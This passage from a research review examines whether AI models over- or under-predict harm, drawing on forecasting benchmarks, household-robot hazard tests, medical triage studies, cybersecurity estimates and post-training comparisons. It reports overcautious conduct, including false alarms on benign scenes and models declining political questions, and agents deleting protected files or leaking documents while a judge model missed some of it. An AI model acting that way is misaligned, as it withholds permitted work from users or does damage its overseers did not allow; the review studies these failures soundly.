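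This pattern is evidence against simple over-prediction. Suppose, for illustration, that a severe attack has a 5% chance of happening and a minor one has a 25% chance, so the chance of an attack of either kind is 30%. An agent that considers only the severe attack will answer 5%, which is 25 points too low. It overestimates how bad an attack would be, but its estimate of the expected damage is still too low because it leaves out the minor attack. The agent's reasoning about Venezuela focuses on the worst case and might sound alarmist, but anyone relying on its forecast would have been underprepared.

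Catastrophizing lowers the forecast probability of whatever event the question names, whether or not that event is welcome, so it can make a forecast too pessimistic as well as too rosy. The 7% in the Iranian case was too pessimistic, because an inspection is good news for most people.

The audit also found other kinds of error. In a case from the paper, the agent gave a 72% chance of a new Nigerian university strike because it took a union leader's threat at face value and dropped the hedge that came with it. Schwarz (2026), in *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident*, describes cases where the agent worked out the right answer and then retreated from it. He suggests that training against overconfidence might be to blame. The same post includes a forecast that the Argentine peso would probably fall sharply, for which the agent wrote seven paragraphs on the case for a fall and a single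 bullet point on what actually happened. Seven of the published cases have a fairly clear good or bad side:

| Event | Forecast | Did it happen? | Signed error for the event | The forecast expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US strike inside Venezuela | 15% | Yes | −85 points | Too little trouble |
| Nuclear inspection in Iran | 7% | Yes | −93 | Too much trouble |
| Direct Israel–Lebanon talks | 3% | Yes | −97 | Too much trouble |
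| UN ceasefire resolution | 8% | Yes | −92 | Too much trouble |
| Direct US–Venezuela contact | 10% | Yes | −90 | Too much trouble |
| Nigerian university strike | 72% | No | +72 | Too much trouble |
| Peso falls by at least 8% | 85% | No | +85 | Too much trouble |

Six of the seven forecasts expected too much trouble, but they can't show whether Opus 4.6 is pessimistic on average, because the researchers selected the worst forecasts and then published the most instructive of those. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 100 events a 5% chance each, and five of them happen. An audit of the worst errors will find the five forecasts that were 95 points too low and miss the other 95, which were each 5 points too high. The average error over all 100 is zero. The five failures would make the forecaster look too pessimistic if the events were peace talks, and too optimistic if they were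 air strikes.

The full set of questions does limit how large the bias can be. Liptay and colleagues report that miscalibration contributed 0.005 to the Opus agent's Brier score. This figure is the average squared gap between forecasts and observed frequencies, so the typical gap is its square root, or about 7 percentage points, and the average signed error can't be larger than that in either direction. The paper describes the agents' calibration curves as sagging, which would mean that events happened somewhat less often than forecast, as in Spiro's results.

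A limit of 7 points rules out severe pessimism about events in general, but the agent could still overstate the chance of harmful events and understate the chance of welcome ones, because those errors would cancel out. A researcher could check this with little work by labelling the harmful events and calculating the signed error on those alone, since FutureSearch has released the questions, the outcomes and a set of forecasts from its strongest system. No study found so far has done this.

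### How bad, as well as how likely

Yes-or-no questions can fail to show that a model exaggerates the size of a harm. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, instead asked models for a range of possible values, including a 90th percentile, which the outcome should exceed only one time in ten. One dataset covered 1,339 measles seasons in American states and territories between 1928 and 1962. The models received the first twelve weeks of case counts and forecast up to twenty weeks ahead.

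More capable models tended to set a higher 90th percentile. This improved their scores in severe outbreaks but worsened them in routine seasons, which are more common, and on long-range forecasts the more capable models did worse overall. A 90th percentile should be above the outcome in most seasons, and the scoring rule allows for that, so the poor scores mean these estimates were too far above the outcomes.

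The same pattern appeared for COVID-19 cases and hyperinflation. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices for the late 1980s, its answer included the possibility that a currency reform would stabilise them, but its estimates still followed the trend. Its middle estimates were about seven million times too high.

A health department that planned for these measles forecasts would overprepare in most years, so in practice the forecasts over-predict harm. This seems to happen because the models extend rapid growth too far, whether or not the thing growing is harmful, and not because they are cautious. Merrill and colleagues found the same problem with American house prices before the 2000s crash and with the treasuries of competing empires in a strategy game, where growth is usually good. They did not find it in artificial series that grew in a straight line before dropping.

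The problem is also easy to miss because most forecasting benchmarks score models on yes-or-no forecasts at a single cutoff. When the researchers converted forecasts from the strategy game to this format, the more capable models scored better.

### Newer models

Evaluations of more recent models rarely report whether forecasts were too high or too low. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and five open-weight models on 287 questions about events that were still undecided on 1 July 2026. On the 54 questions also listed on the prediction market Polymarket, the leading agents roughly matched the market price. The paper reports only a version of the Brier score and an unsigned calibration error, neither of which shows the direction of the errors.

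Two other benchmarks also don't show whether models' probabilities were too high or too low. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes results for BTF-3, the 1,907-question successor to BTF-2, as a single pooled score on the Brier scale. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models, including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions. On recent events, the Claude models did only slightly better than a forecaster who gives every question the same base rate, which shows how little they could tell from a question alone.

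Even if someone calculated a signed error, refusals could distort it. Wang and colleagues scored each model only on the questions it answered, and they note that the two GPT-6 models declined some questions, mostly political ones. If a model declines the questions on which it would have predicted the most harm, the signed error on the rest will understate how pessimistic the model is.

The clearest recent evidence on the direction of the error comes from models' forecasts about their own work, and it suggests they are too optimistic. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports on a model that estimated its chance of resolving open conjectures in geometry. On 87 problems, its average estimate was 61.7%, and it solved nine, or 10.3%. This means it predicted a failure rate of about 38%, while the actual rate was about 90%, a signed error of −51 points. Some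 of this gap may come from selection, because the model chose the problems itself and gave each an estimate of at least 50%, so it would tend to pick problems whose difficulty it had underestimated.

*OWE-Bench* (2026) has a similar result for engineering tasks. Models read the logs of their own attempts and predicted their scores on hidden test cases. The predictions were too high on average, even though the models were told that the hidden cases differed from the ones used in development and were asked for the main risk.

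These results concern models judging their own work, where failure means a failed proof or a low engineering score and nobody is injured. Models may behave differently when judging a stranger's rash or a tree surgeon's climb, so the results can't rule out over-prediction in such cases. But they are evidence against the idea that recent models have a general pessimism that raises every forecast of failure.

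## Do models see too much danger in physical, medical and security settings?

Studies of household robots, medical triage and cybersecurity cover kinds of harm that forecasting questions mostly leave out. The clearest over-prediction is in household scenes, where one model labeled most of the harmless ones dangerous. In medicine, models tend to overestimate urgency when they choose from a fixed list and underestimate it in conversation. In security, they mostly gave lower estimates than people did.

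Almost all of these studies compare models with human opinion, because nobody checked whether the harm occurred, such as a shock from the kettle or a break-in by hackers at the company. They can show that a model predicts more danger than a doctor or a security professional does, but these experts may also be wrong.

### Household scenes

Watering a houseplant is usually safe, but it can be dangerous if there is a power strip underneath. *EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that take images as well as text can tell safe actions from risky ones in a given scene, since such models can plan the actions of robots. The researchers photographed 329 scenes in places like homes and laboratories, paired each with a proposed action and labelled the action risky or benign. In 75 of the 150 benign cases, the scene contained a hazard but the action avoided it, for example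 by moving the power strip instead of watering the plant. The other 75 scenes did not contain the hazard.

Gemini 2.5 Pro called 125 of the 150 benign cases (83.3%) risky. Only 75 of the benign cases had a hazard nearby, so at least 50 of the false alarms came from cases without one. The model's overall accuracy was 58.4%, which implies that it caught about 93% of the risky cases, but a model that always answered "risky" would have scored 54.4%. Four students who judged a sample of 40 scenes agreed with the labels 85.6% of the time, so the labels aren't arbitrary.

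These are yes-or-no answers, so a low threshold for reporting danger could also produce false alarms, as with Llama's predictions of conflict. But an accurate forecast should be close to zero once the hazard is gone, so only an extremely low threshold could explain at least 50 false alarms of this kind. Inflated forecasts seem more likely, although nobody asked the model for probabilities. The model may also have taken the question as a hint that something was wrong.

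The same model can raise too many false alarms in safe situations and still miss real dangers. Choi and colleagues ran a second test on simulated household tasks, each with exactly one risky step. GPT-5.1 flagged 29% of the safe steps and missed 36% of the risky ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 57% of the safe steps and missed 12% of the risky ones.

In the photographs, models over-reported conspicuous dangers such as fire, electricity, slippery floors and sharp objects. They under-reported crushing, contamination and chemical exposure, which are harder to see and require some thought about what the action will cause. Models also often raised an alarm for the wrong reason. When Gemini correctly called a scene risky, it identified the actual hazard only 29.3% of the time.

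A warning about the wrong hazard may not prevent an accident. The researchers passed warnings to other models, which chose the robot's next action. These models picked the right precaution 90.4% of the time when the warning was right about both the hazard and the type of risk, and 28.4% of the time when it was wrong about both.

Whether a model over-predicts danger overall also depends on how many of the cases are benign. Let π be the share of cases that are risky, r the share of risky cases that the model flags, and a the share of benign cases that it flags. The model flags rπ + a(1 − π) of all cases, which exceeds the true share by

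a(1 − π) − (1 − r)π.

The first term covers false alarms, and the second covers misses. The table below applies Gemini's rates on the photographs (r = 93%, a = 83%) to different mixes of cases.

| Cases that are risky | Cases flagged | Excess | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 93% | −2 points | 96% |
| 54% (the actual test) | 89% | +34 points | 57% |
| 10% | 84% | +74 points | 11% |
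| 1% | 83% | +82 points | 1% |

With the same rates, the model would slightly under-predict danger where nearly everything is dangerous and greatly over-predict it where almost nothing is. Ordinary housework is probably closer to the second case. The reported figures imply that about 16% of the steps in the simulated tasks were risky, and only 22.2% of Gemini's alarms were right.

Choi and colleagues trained two small guardrails to do better. The larger one let through 61.5% of the safe steps, compared with 42.8% for Gemini, but GPT-5.1 let through 71.0% without the special training. So the extreme result for Gemini doesn't carry over to every large model, though GPT-5.1 also flagged about twice as many steps as were risky. (Some predictive guardrails have the opposite fault and miss risks, as a later section explains.)

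### Medical triage

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. A model over-triages when it recommends more urgent care than the patient needs, and under-triages when it recommends less.

*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 527 cases with a clear answer, drawn from health conversations, forum posts and written case descriptions. The answer was one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department immediately. Panels of five emergency physicians labelled most of the cases, and the rest kept their labels from earlier datasets. Each model handled every case in two formats. In one, it chose a level from the list. In the other, it replied to the patient normally, and GPT-4.1 inferred the level from the reply.

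| Model | Over-triage, list | Under-triage, list | Over-triage, conversation | Under-triage, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 2.5% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.2% | 8.5% | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 5.7% | 5.7% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.2% | 2.5% | 6.8% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.5% | 16.5% | 3.6% | 28.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.3% | 15.4% | 2.5% | 35.7% |

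With the list, nine of the twelve models over-triaged more often than they under-triaged. In conversation, all twelve under-triaged more often.

The mix of cases affects the rates here too. Half of the cases (262) were emergencies, which a model can't over-triage because no level is more urgent. Of the other 265, Gemini 2.5 Pro over-triaged about 36% when it chose from the list, twice the rate in the table. A model also can't under-triage the 77 patients who only needed to monitor themselves at home. The pattern holds after allowing for both limits, and all twelve models still under-triaged more often in conversation. Half of the 50 cases in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* also needed immediate emergency care.

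A fixed estimate of the danger does not easily explain the change of direction, because each model saw the same cases in both formats. Either the format changed the estimate, or the replies failed to convey the urgency that the model would have chosen from a list. There was less alarm in conversation, although Guo and colleagues' complaint about over-cautious health answers might suggest there would be more. Mistakes by GPT-4.1 in reading the replies could account for some of the gap, though it agreed with human readers at least as often as they agreed with each other. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) also examines how the multiple-choice format produces apparent errors.

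In the largest study, *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (2026), Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues gave seven models notes on 39,375 real patient visits to a Greek emergency department. They compared the models' urgency scores with the ones physicians had assigned at the time. All seven models rated patients as more urgent, on average, than the physicians did.

The models also predicted whether each patient needed hospital admission, and they erred in different directions. Qwen 3 and DeepSeek v3.1 wrongly predicted admission three to five times as often as they missed one. GPT-5 in its thinking mode missed more admissions than it wrongly predicted, even though it had overrated urgency. In its faster instant mode, it predicted admission for fewer than a quarter of the patients whom physicians admitted. A general tendency to exaggerate danger should have raised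 both the urgency ratings and the number of predicted admissions.

An average can also hide errors about the sickest patients. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) compared five models with human triage on a five-level scale, where level 1 means the patient needs resuscitation. Gemini 3 Flash gave level 1 to 1.6% of patients, when the correct share was 16.8%, and it put 78% of true level-1 cases at level 2. A model that rates everyone close to the same fairly urgent level will overrate the mild cases and underrate the worst ones.

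Several smaller studies report both kinds of error. *ALLMTS* (2026) re-ran two earlier triage methods with GPT-5.2 on 50 scenarios. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models on questions about respiratory problems. *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage* used a small set of cases involving cancer patients.

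| Setting | Model | Over-triage | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| General scenarios, first method | GPT-5.2 | 20% | 10% |
| General scenarios, second method | GPT-5.2 | 24% | 18% |
| Respiratory questions | ChatGPT-5.5 | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| Respiratory questions | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.7% | 9.3% |
| Respiratory questions | Grok 4.1 | 7.3% | 13.3% |
| Gynaecological cancer | ChatGPT | 15% | 5% |
| Gynaecological cancer | OpenEvidence | 20% | 10% |

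The respiratory study found no strong tendency towards caution, and two of its three models under-triaged more than they over-triaged. In high-risk cases, the under-triage rate rose to 8% for ChatGPT-5.5, 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1. GPT-5.2's over-triage seems to come partly from relying on the model's own estimate of urgency, because a system that gave it explicit triage rules cut over-triage to zero and under-triage to 2%.

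*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) also found that strong models both recommend unnecessary care and miss needed care, and that their advice can change with medically irrelevant details in how a patient writes. In *ELICITED* (2026), GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less likely than some open-weight models to underrate urgency by several levels. They also reported lower confidence when they made these errors, which could help staff decide which cases to check.

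Over-triage doesn't necessarily show over-prediction, because a model that sends more patients to hospital than a doctor does may just be willing to send them at a lower risk. A more direct test would be to ask the model for the probability that each patient will deteriorate and compare its answers with what happened.

The labels are uncertain too. Linzmayer and colleagues set aside 217 cases because the physicians disagreed so much. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (2026) warns that the urgency levels nurses assign are not a perfect standard. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) cites research that measured nurses' triage errors across American emergency departments. If staff already overrate urgency to be safe, a model that matches their ratings also overrates it.

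### Cybersecurity

In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, five models and 50 people read a fictional technology company's answers to 18 questions about its security and rated the risk in each answer from 0 to 10. The models rated the risk lower on average (1.94) than the people did (3.60). ChatGPT 5 came closest to the human average with 2.92, while the other four models averaged between 1.50 and 1.87. The models largely agreed with people about which answers were more worrying (the correlation between average ratings was 0.81).

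It isn't clear who was right. The researchers made most of the company's answers reassuring, as such answers tend to be in practice. Someone who has audited real companies might discount them more than a model would. There is no record of breaches to check the ratings against, and a rating of 2 out of 10 doesn't mean a 20% chance of a breach.

The human respondents also disagreed with each other. Their ratings had an average standard deviation of 2.44, larger than the 1.66 gap between people and models. Only 21 of the 50 worked in information security, and most of the others had other jobs in technology. Senior and specialist respondents gave an average rating of 3.87, and the rest gave 3.12, which is not significantly different from ChatGPT 5's average. If seniority improves people's judgement of these risks, the models probably underestimate them, but seniority might just make people more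 suspicious.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates, discuss them and then revise them. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated probabilities and quantities for how AI would affect ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the same estimates in the roles of five different experts.

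For probabilities, such as the chance that a step in the attack succeeds, the model's estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. But its estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. This makes a large difference to the total, because the expected annual loss is

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per successful attack.

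If a model agreed with the experts about the probability but estimated each of the three quantities to be 70% lower, its expected loss would be 0.3³, or 2.7%, of theirs. That is an extreme case, but the experts expected a much larger increase in total risk than the model did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The measles forecasts that Merrill and colleagues studied overstated the harm, so models don't consistently overstate or understate the size of a harm.

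This comparison covers one model and one type of attack, and the experts' figures are guesses too. The experts disagreed with each other most about the quantities, which is also where the model differed from them most. However, one of the model's faults is clear even without the experts' figures. It sometimes predicted that a more capable AI system would help attackers less than a less capable one, even though the prompt explained that the more capable system could do everything the other could.

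### Seeing a risk and taking it

In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models DOSPERT, a standard questionnaire that covers areas such as finance, health and recreation. It asks how likely respondents would be to do something and, separately, how risky it seems to them. Like the tasks that Sun and colleagues used, it can separate what respondents believe about a risk from how they feel about taking it.

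If someone refuses to go skydiving but rates it as less risky than most people do, a high estimate of the danger can't be the reason. They might dislike taking risks or expect not to enjoy the jump much.

Zhou and colleagues report that models were far more concerned than people about moral and health risks. Their other main result is worded ambiguously. It may mean that models were much less willing than people to take risks of any kind, including extreme sports, but often rated the same risks as less serious, which would support the separation view. Or it may mean that models rated all these risks as serious but were less reluctant than people to take them. On either reading, the models' risk ratings and their stated willingness to take risks are poor guides to each other.

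The results also have limited relevance to current assistants, because most of the models tested were GPT-4o or older. A language model can't go skydiving, so its stated willingness to skydive may reflect the character it is playing or what it would recommend to a user. The human answers are opinions about risk, and the comparison includes no accident rates to check them against.

### Judging what an agent has done

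Developers also use models to judge whether an agent acted dangerously, by having them read the record of its work. Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *OPENAGENTSAFETY*, ran agents on 356 tasks with real tools, such as a web browser and a file system, in an isolated environment. GPT-4.1 then classed each run as safe, unsafe or a failure. A run was a failure if the agent never reached the point where it could do harm, for example because it couldn't log in to a website.

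Two experts also labelled a sample of 100 runs. They classed 20.7% as failures and 71.7% as unsafe, while GPT-4.1 classed 42.4% as failures and 35.9% as unsafe. GPT-4.1 underestimated harm partly because it tended to treat error messages as a sign that the agent had got stuck, even when the agent recovered and went on to do something dangerous. It also missed cases where an agent carried out an unsafe request without explicitly agreeing to it.

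Leaving out the runs that the experts classed as failures, a small Qwen model trained to judge agents called 80.8% of runs unsafe, while the experts called 90.4% unsafe. Across all runs it called 81.5% unsafe, which makes it seem too alarmed, but it had no "failure" option and had to call the stalled runs either safe or unsafe. As with the household scenes, whether the model seems too alarmed or not alarmed enough depends on the mix of cases.

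This study also has the measure of harm that depends least on opinion, a script that checked whether the agent had done concrete damage in each task, such as deleting a protected file or leaking a document. Depending on the agent, GPT-4.1 judged between 6% and 15% of tasks safe when the script had found damage. For most agents, it still flagged more tasks as unsafe than the script did. For o3-mini, GPT-4.1 flagged 73% and the script flagged 32%. GPT-4.1 was also meant to catch unsafe attempts that had no lasting effect, so its higher rates don't show that it over-predicted harm.

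## Does safety training cause the tilt?

The errors described so far come mostly from finished assistants, so they can't show whether safety training tilted the forecasts or the tilt was already there. To find out, a researcher has to compare versions of the same model that were trained differently.

### Why products are the wrong comparison

Comparisons between models mix up safety training with other differences, as Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge. If Claude gave higher harm forecasts than GPT, the reason might be that Anthropic trained it harder for safety. But the two models also learned from different text, probably differ in size and had different training in everything else, from coding to tone, and any of these differences could explain the gap. Models from the same company can also differ, as Anthropic's did on OptimismBench.

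Comparing a base model with its chat version removes some of these problems. The two share an architecture and pretraining data, so any difference must come from post-training or from how the researcher prompts them. The comparison still can't show which part of post-training is responsible, because the same process also teaches a model to follow instructions, solve problems and sound friendly.

### Eleven base models and their chat versions

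Cho and Koshiyama compared eleven such pairs, asking each version for the chance of success and the chance of failure in the same sixty scenarios. Their score, Skew, is the sum of the two answers minus 100, so it can't show which outcome a model rated more likely. The table gives the sums themselves, rounded to whole numbers.

| Model | Base version's total | Chat version's total | Change (points) |
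|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 115 | 109 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88 | 79 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 100 | 85 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 116 | 102 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 116 | 100 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 66 | 107 | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 94 | 119 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 102 | 122 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97 | 112 | +15.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 83 | 136 | +53.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 108 | 105 | −2.8 |

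All five Qwen pairs moved down, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and all four Llama pairs moved up, by 15.2 to 40.9 points. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that post-training sets the direction of a model's bias, and that this direction varies by model family.

The results show that post-training can change a model's numbers a lot, and in different ways for different models, but not that it made Qwen more pessimistic or Llama more optimistic. The clearest example is Gemma's chat version, whose two answers add up to 136, an average of 68% across questions about opposite outcomes. It seems to agree with whatever the question proposes. Post-training didn't reliably make the answers more coherent either, since the total moved closer to 100 in five pairs and further away in six. Cho and Koshiyama have released all the responses, so someone could rescale each pair of answers and check whether the probability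 of failure rose or fell.

Three of the base models often failed to give a usable number, while the rest gave one at least 91% of the time. For the two larger Llama models, the failures were mostly formatting errors and didn't depend on whether the question concerned success or failure, so they are less likely to have seriously distorted the results. The Mistral model gave a usable number only 11% of the time, which is too little data to rely on.

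Nine pairs moved in line with their family, but models in one family share much of their training, so the Qwen and Llama results are closer to two or three independent tests than to nine. Five falls out of five would have a one in 32 chance of happening by luck only if each pair were a separate coin toss.

### Keeping the format the same

A base model and its chat version usually answer in different formats, and this difference can look like an effect of training. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, show how to check for this. They tested 120 pairs of base and tuned models on 10,050 decisions that people made in bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games, and in repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

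They ended each prompt partway through a reply and read off the probability the model assigned to each permitted next word, such as "accept" or "reject". This works even for a base model that would produce rambling text if asked for a percentage. They still had to drop pairs in which either model assigned less than 80% of its probability to the permitted words.

The base model predicted people's choices better than its post-trained version in 213 of the 235 valid comparisons. It still won about five times as many comparisons as the post-trained version when both received plain text, and also when both received the chat format. Format therefore can't explain most of the difference, so post-training must have changed the predictions.

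Shapira and colleagues think tuned models predict that people will behave as they should, while real people bluff and retaliate. This fits their finding that the tuned models did better on one-off games and simple lotteries, where textbook behaviour is a better guide. If the same tendency affected harm forecasts, a tuned model might predict that a tree surgeon will check every knot, and so under-predict accidents. This is speculative, and the study can't test it because it measured the correlation between predictions and choices, which would stay the same if a model added 10 points to every forecast.

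Post-training has a more obvious effect on advice. In 10 of 20 decision scenarios from *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), the base version of Llama favoured the option that fits alignment training. The tuned version favoured it in 19, and GPT and Claude favoured it in all 20. The base model's even split needn't reflect balanced judgement, because random answers would also favour each option about half the time. But the tuned models' strong default can't come from guessing. This default concerns what to recommend, and it could change while the forecasts stayed the same, as the separation view holds.

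### Training for harmlessness alone

Ouyang and colleagues, in a study that first appeared in 2024, came closer to isolating the effect of safety training. They began with a version of Mistral 7B that OpenPipe had already optimised, so it was probably not strictly a base model. They fine-tuned one copy on examples of harmlessness, one on examples of helpfulness, one on examples of honesty, and a fourth on all three sets. In one harmlessness example, a user asks how to make a bomb and the good answer is a refusal. Each set had only about 60 examples, a quarter of which they held back for testing.

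They then gave each model an imaginary $10 and asked how much it would put into a gamble with an even chance of doubling the stake or losing it. The starting model invested $6.98 on average. The harmlessness copy invested exactly $5 every time, the helpfulness copy $4.98 and the honesty copy somewhat less. The combined copy invested only $1.82. On a separate question, it answered that it was risk-averse about 98% of the time, whereas the harmlessness copy answered that it was risk-neutral.

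Training on harmlessness alone made the model no more cautious than training on helpfulness did, which counts against the view that safety data in particular causes the tilt. The combined copy's extra caution may come from mixing the three aims or from training on three times as many examples as the other copies. The study did not include a copy fine-tuned on 180 examples unrelated to values, which would have shown how much any fine-tuning of that length changes the answers.

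The combined copy still invested the least when the researchers told every model to love risk. In a more realistic test, the models received past returns for American shares and government bonds and divided their money between the two. With figures from recessions, the starting model put 43% into shares and the combined copy put in 4%. With figures from other periods, the starting model put in 54% and the combined copy 35%. The combined copy therefore responded more strongly to the evidence than the starting model did.

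*AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) extends the work to 50 models and reports that a 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduces its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%.

Appetite for risk is a preference, though. In the $10 gamble, for example, the question states the odds, so a model that invests less isn't estimating a higher chance of losing. The gamble also breaks even on average, so the cautious copy gave up no expected profit.

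### Is an investment forecast a belief?

The same 2024 study also tested forecasts. The researchers gave the models transcripts of large American companies' earnings calls from 2015 to 2019. From each passage, a model inferred how the company planned to change its capital spending (spending on assets such as buildings and equipment) over the next year. The researchers scored the answers from −1 for a substantial cut to +1 for a substantial increase, and averaged the scores for each call.

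The starting model's average score was 0.124. The harmlessness copy averaged 0.050, the highest of the four fine-tuned copies, and the combined copy averaged 0.001. Ouyang and colleagues then compared the scores with what companies spent two quarters later. Scores from the three single-purpose copies were more strongly related to later spending than the starting model's scores were, while the combined copy's scores had no statistically significant relationship with it. They conclude that some alignment improves forecasts, but that too much makes forecasts overly cautious. They predict that this could lead companies to invest too little, though no company acted on these forecasts.

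The question tests what the model believes a company will do, so a taste for safe investments shouldn't affect the answer. But the scoring makes it hard to tell a pessimistic answer from an empty one. "No change" scored 0, and so did "no information is provided", the reply the prompt requested for passages with nothing relevant. A model that expected widespread cuts would have a negative average. The combined copy averaged 0.001, as it would if it had declined to make a forecast nearly every time, so its caution may be closer to a refusal than to a prediction of bad news. Even a forecast of spending cuts wouldn't clearly be a prediction of harm.

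It is also uncertain whether moderate alignment made the forecasts more accurate. The honesty copy's coefficient, the change in later spending that goes with a one-point change in score, was 0.53, compared with 0.06 for the starting model. But halving every score would double this coefficient without improving any forecast. The full statistical model, which also included facts such as each company's cash flow and debt, explained 87.3% of the variation in spending whichever copy supplied the scores. There may be some real improvement, though, because the single-purpose copies' scores predicted spending up to six quarters ahead, while the starting model's stopped being useful after four.

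The fine-tuned copies' scores had almost no correlation with the starting model's (0.015 to 0.071). If fine-tuning had only made every forecast slightly less optimistic, the correlation would be close to 1. Fine-tuning changed which companies the models expected to spend more, so "tilt" is a poor description of its effect.

### Less tolerance for risk, more confidence

In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) studied full post-training instead of a small added dose. They gave models a standard questionnaire for investors, with questions such as whether to take $1,000 in cash or a 5% chance of $100,000. A higher score means more tolerance for risk. The score fell from 27.8 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to 25.6 for the tuned version, and from 26.9 to 22.7 for Qwen2.5-7B. These drops are small, and all four scores count as "average" on the questionnaire's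 scale. The same two models had moved in opposite directions on OptimismBench, so we can't infer how a model's attitude to risk has changed from a change in Skew.

Post-training had a bigger effect on how well the models could adopt an attitude when prompted. The base Llama's score went from 21.4 with a cautious prompt to 31.2 with an aggressive one, while the tuned version's went from 14.7 to 42.2. Ouyang and colleagues found the opposite, that prompts could hardly shift a model's caution. One possible reason is that full post-training teaches a model to follow all kinds of instructions, while a short fine-tune on 180 examples mostly teaches it one way to answer.

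The tuned models were also more consistent. When the models chose between lotteries with stated odds, Wang and colleagues' best formula predicted 94% of the tuned Llama's choices and 70% of the base version's. A base model's answers are noisier, so researchers need many repeats to detect a small change in its forecasts.

Feedback training also makes models sound more confident. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked models common-sense questions before and after this training and had them rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. After training, the ratings clustered near 10.

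They traced this to reward models, the systems that score answers during reinforcement learning. They attached a high confidence rating to one copy of an answer and a low rating to another copy. One reward model scored the high-confidence copy higher for 97% of good answers and for 87% of answers marked in the data as the worse of two.

Feedback training often made the models more accurate as well as more confident, so the added confidence didn't always worsen calibration. In Leng and colleagues' detailed results, calibration error fell in 13 of 24 comparisons and rose in 11, although they say that standard feedback training harmed calibration.

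Confidence in one's own answers isn't a harm forecast, but a simple model shows what a similar overconfidence would do to one. Suppose that training pushes every probability away from 50% by raising the odds to a power k:

f/(1 − f) = (q/(1 − q))ᵏ,

where q is the real chance of harm and f is the forecast. With k = 2, a 70% risk becomes 84%, but a 20% risk becomes 6% and a 2% risk becomes 0.04%. Such a model would exaggerate likely harms and understate unlikely ones, which include most accidents. Overconfidence of this kind would therefore work against the inflation view in the cases people usually worry about.

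The inflation view suggests that reward models might learn from cautious raters to prefer warnings, and the method could also test this. A researcher could give a reward model two replies about a climb that are identical except that one puts the risk at 2% and the other at 20%. If the reward model scored the 20% reply higher even when accident records supported 2%, training a language model against it would push harm forecasts up.

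### Errors learned from people

A model might also have learned to exaggerate danger from what people wrote, before any safety training.

Spiro compared three models' average errors with those of human forecasters on Metaculus, topic by topic. For questions resolved before ChatGPT came out, the two sets of averages correlated at 0.87, and Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases from their training text. The table gives the average signed errors.

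| Topic | Human questions before ChatGPT | Human error (points) | Models' error, all periods (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 16 | +25.0 | +24.9 |
| Society | 31 | +13.3 | +16.7 |
| Health | 34 | −1.6 | +12.1 |
| Economics | 20 | +0.1 | +7.9 |
| Geopolitics | 90 | +6.8 | +7.4 |

The correlation of 0.87 is across these five rows, not across individual questions. It falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053), and without the technology row it drops to about 0.55. For questions resolved after ChatGPT's release, it was −0.28, though that figure is based on even fewer questions. A correlation also doesn't measure the overall level of the errors. On health and economics, people were close to right on average while the models' forecasts were 12 and 8 points too high, so human error can't be the whole explanation.

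The similarity might come from the questions. If most technology questions ask about things that don't happen, any poorly informed forecaster will overestimate their likelihood, whether or not it learned from people. The three models' errors on individual questions were also closely correlated (0.77 on average). Shared training text could explain this, but so could similar post-training, as Spiro acknowledges.

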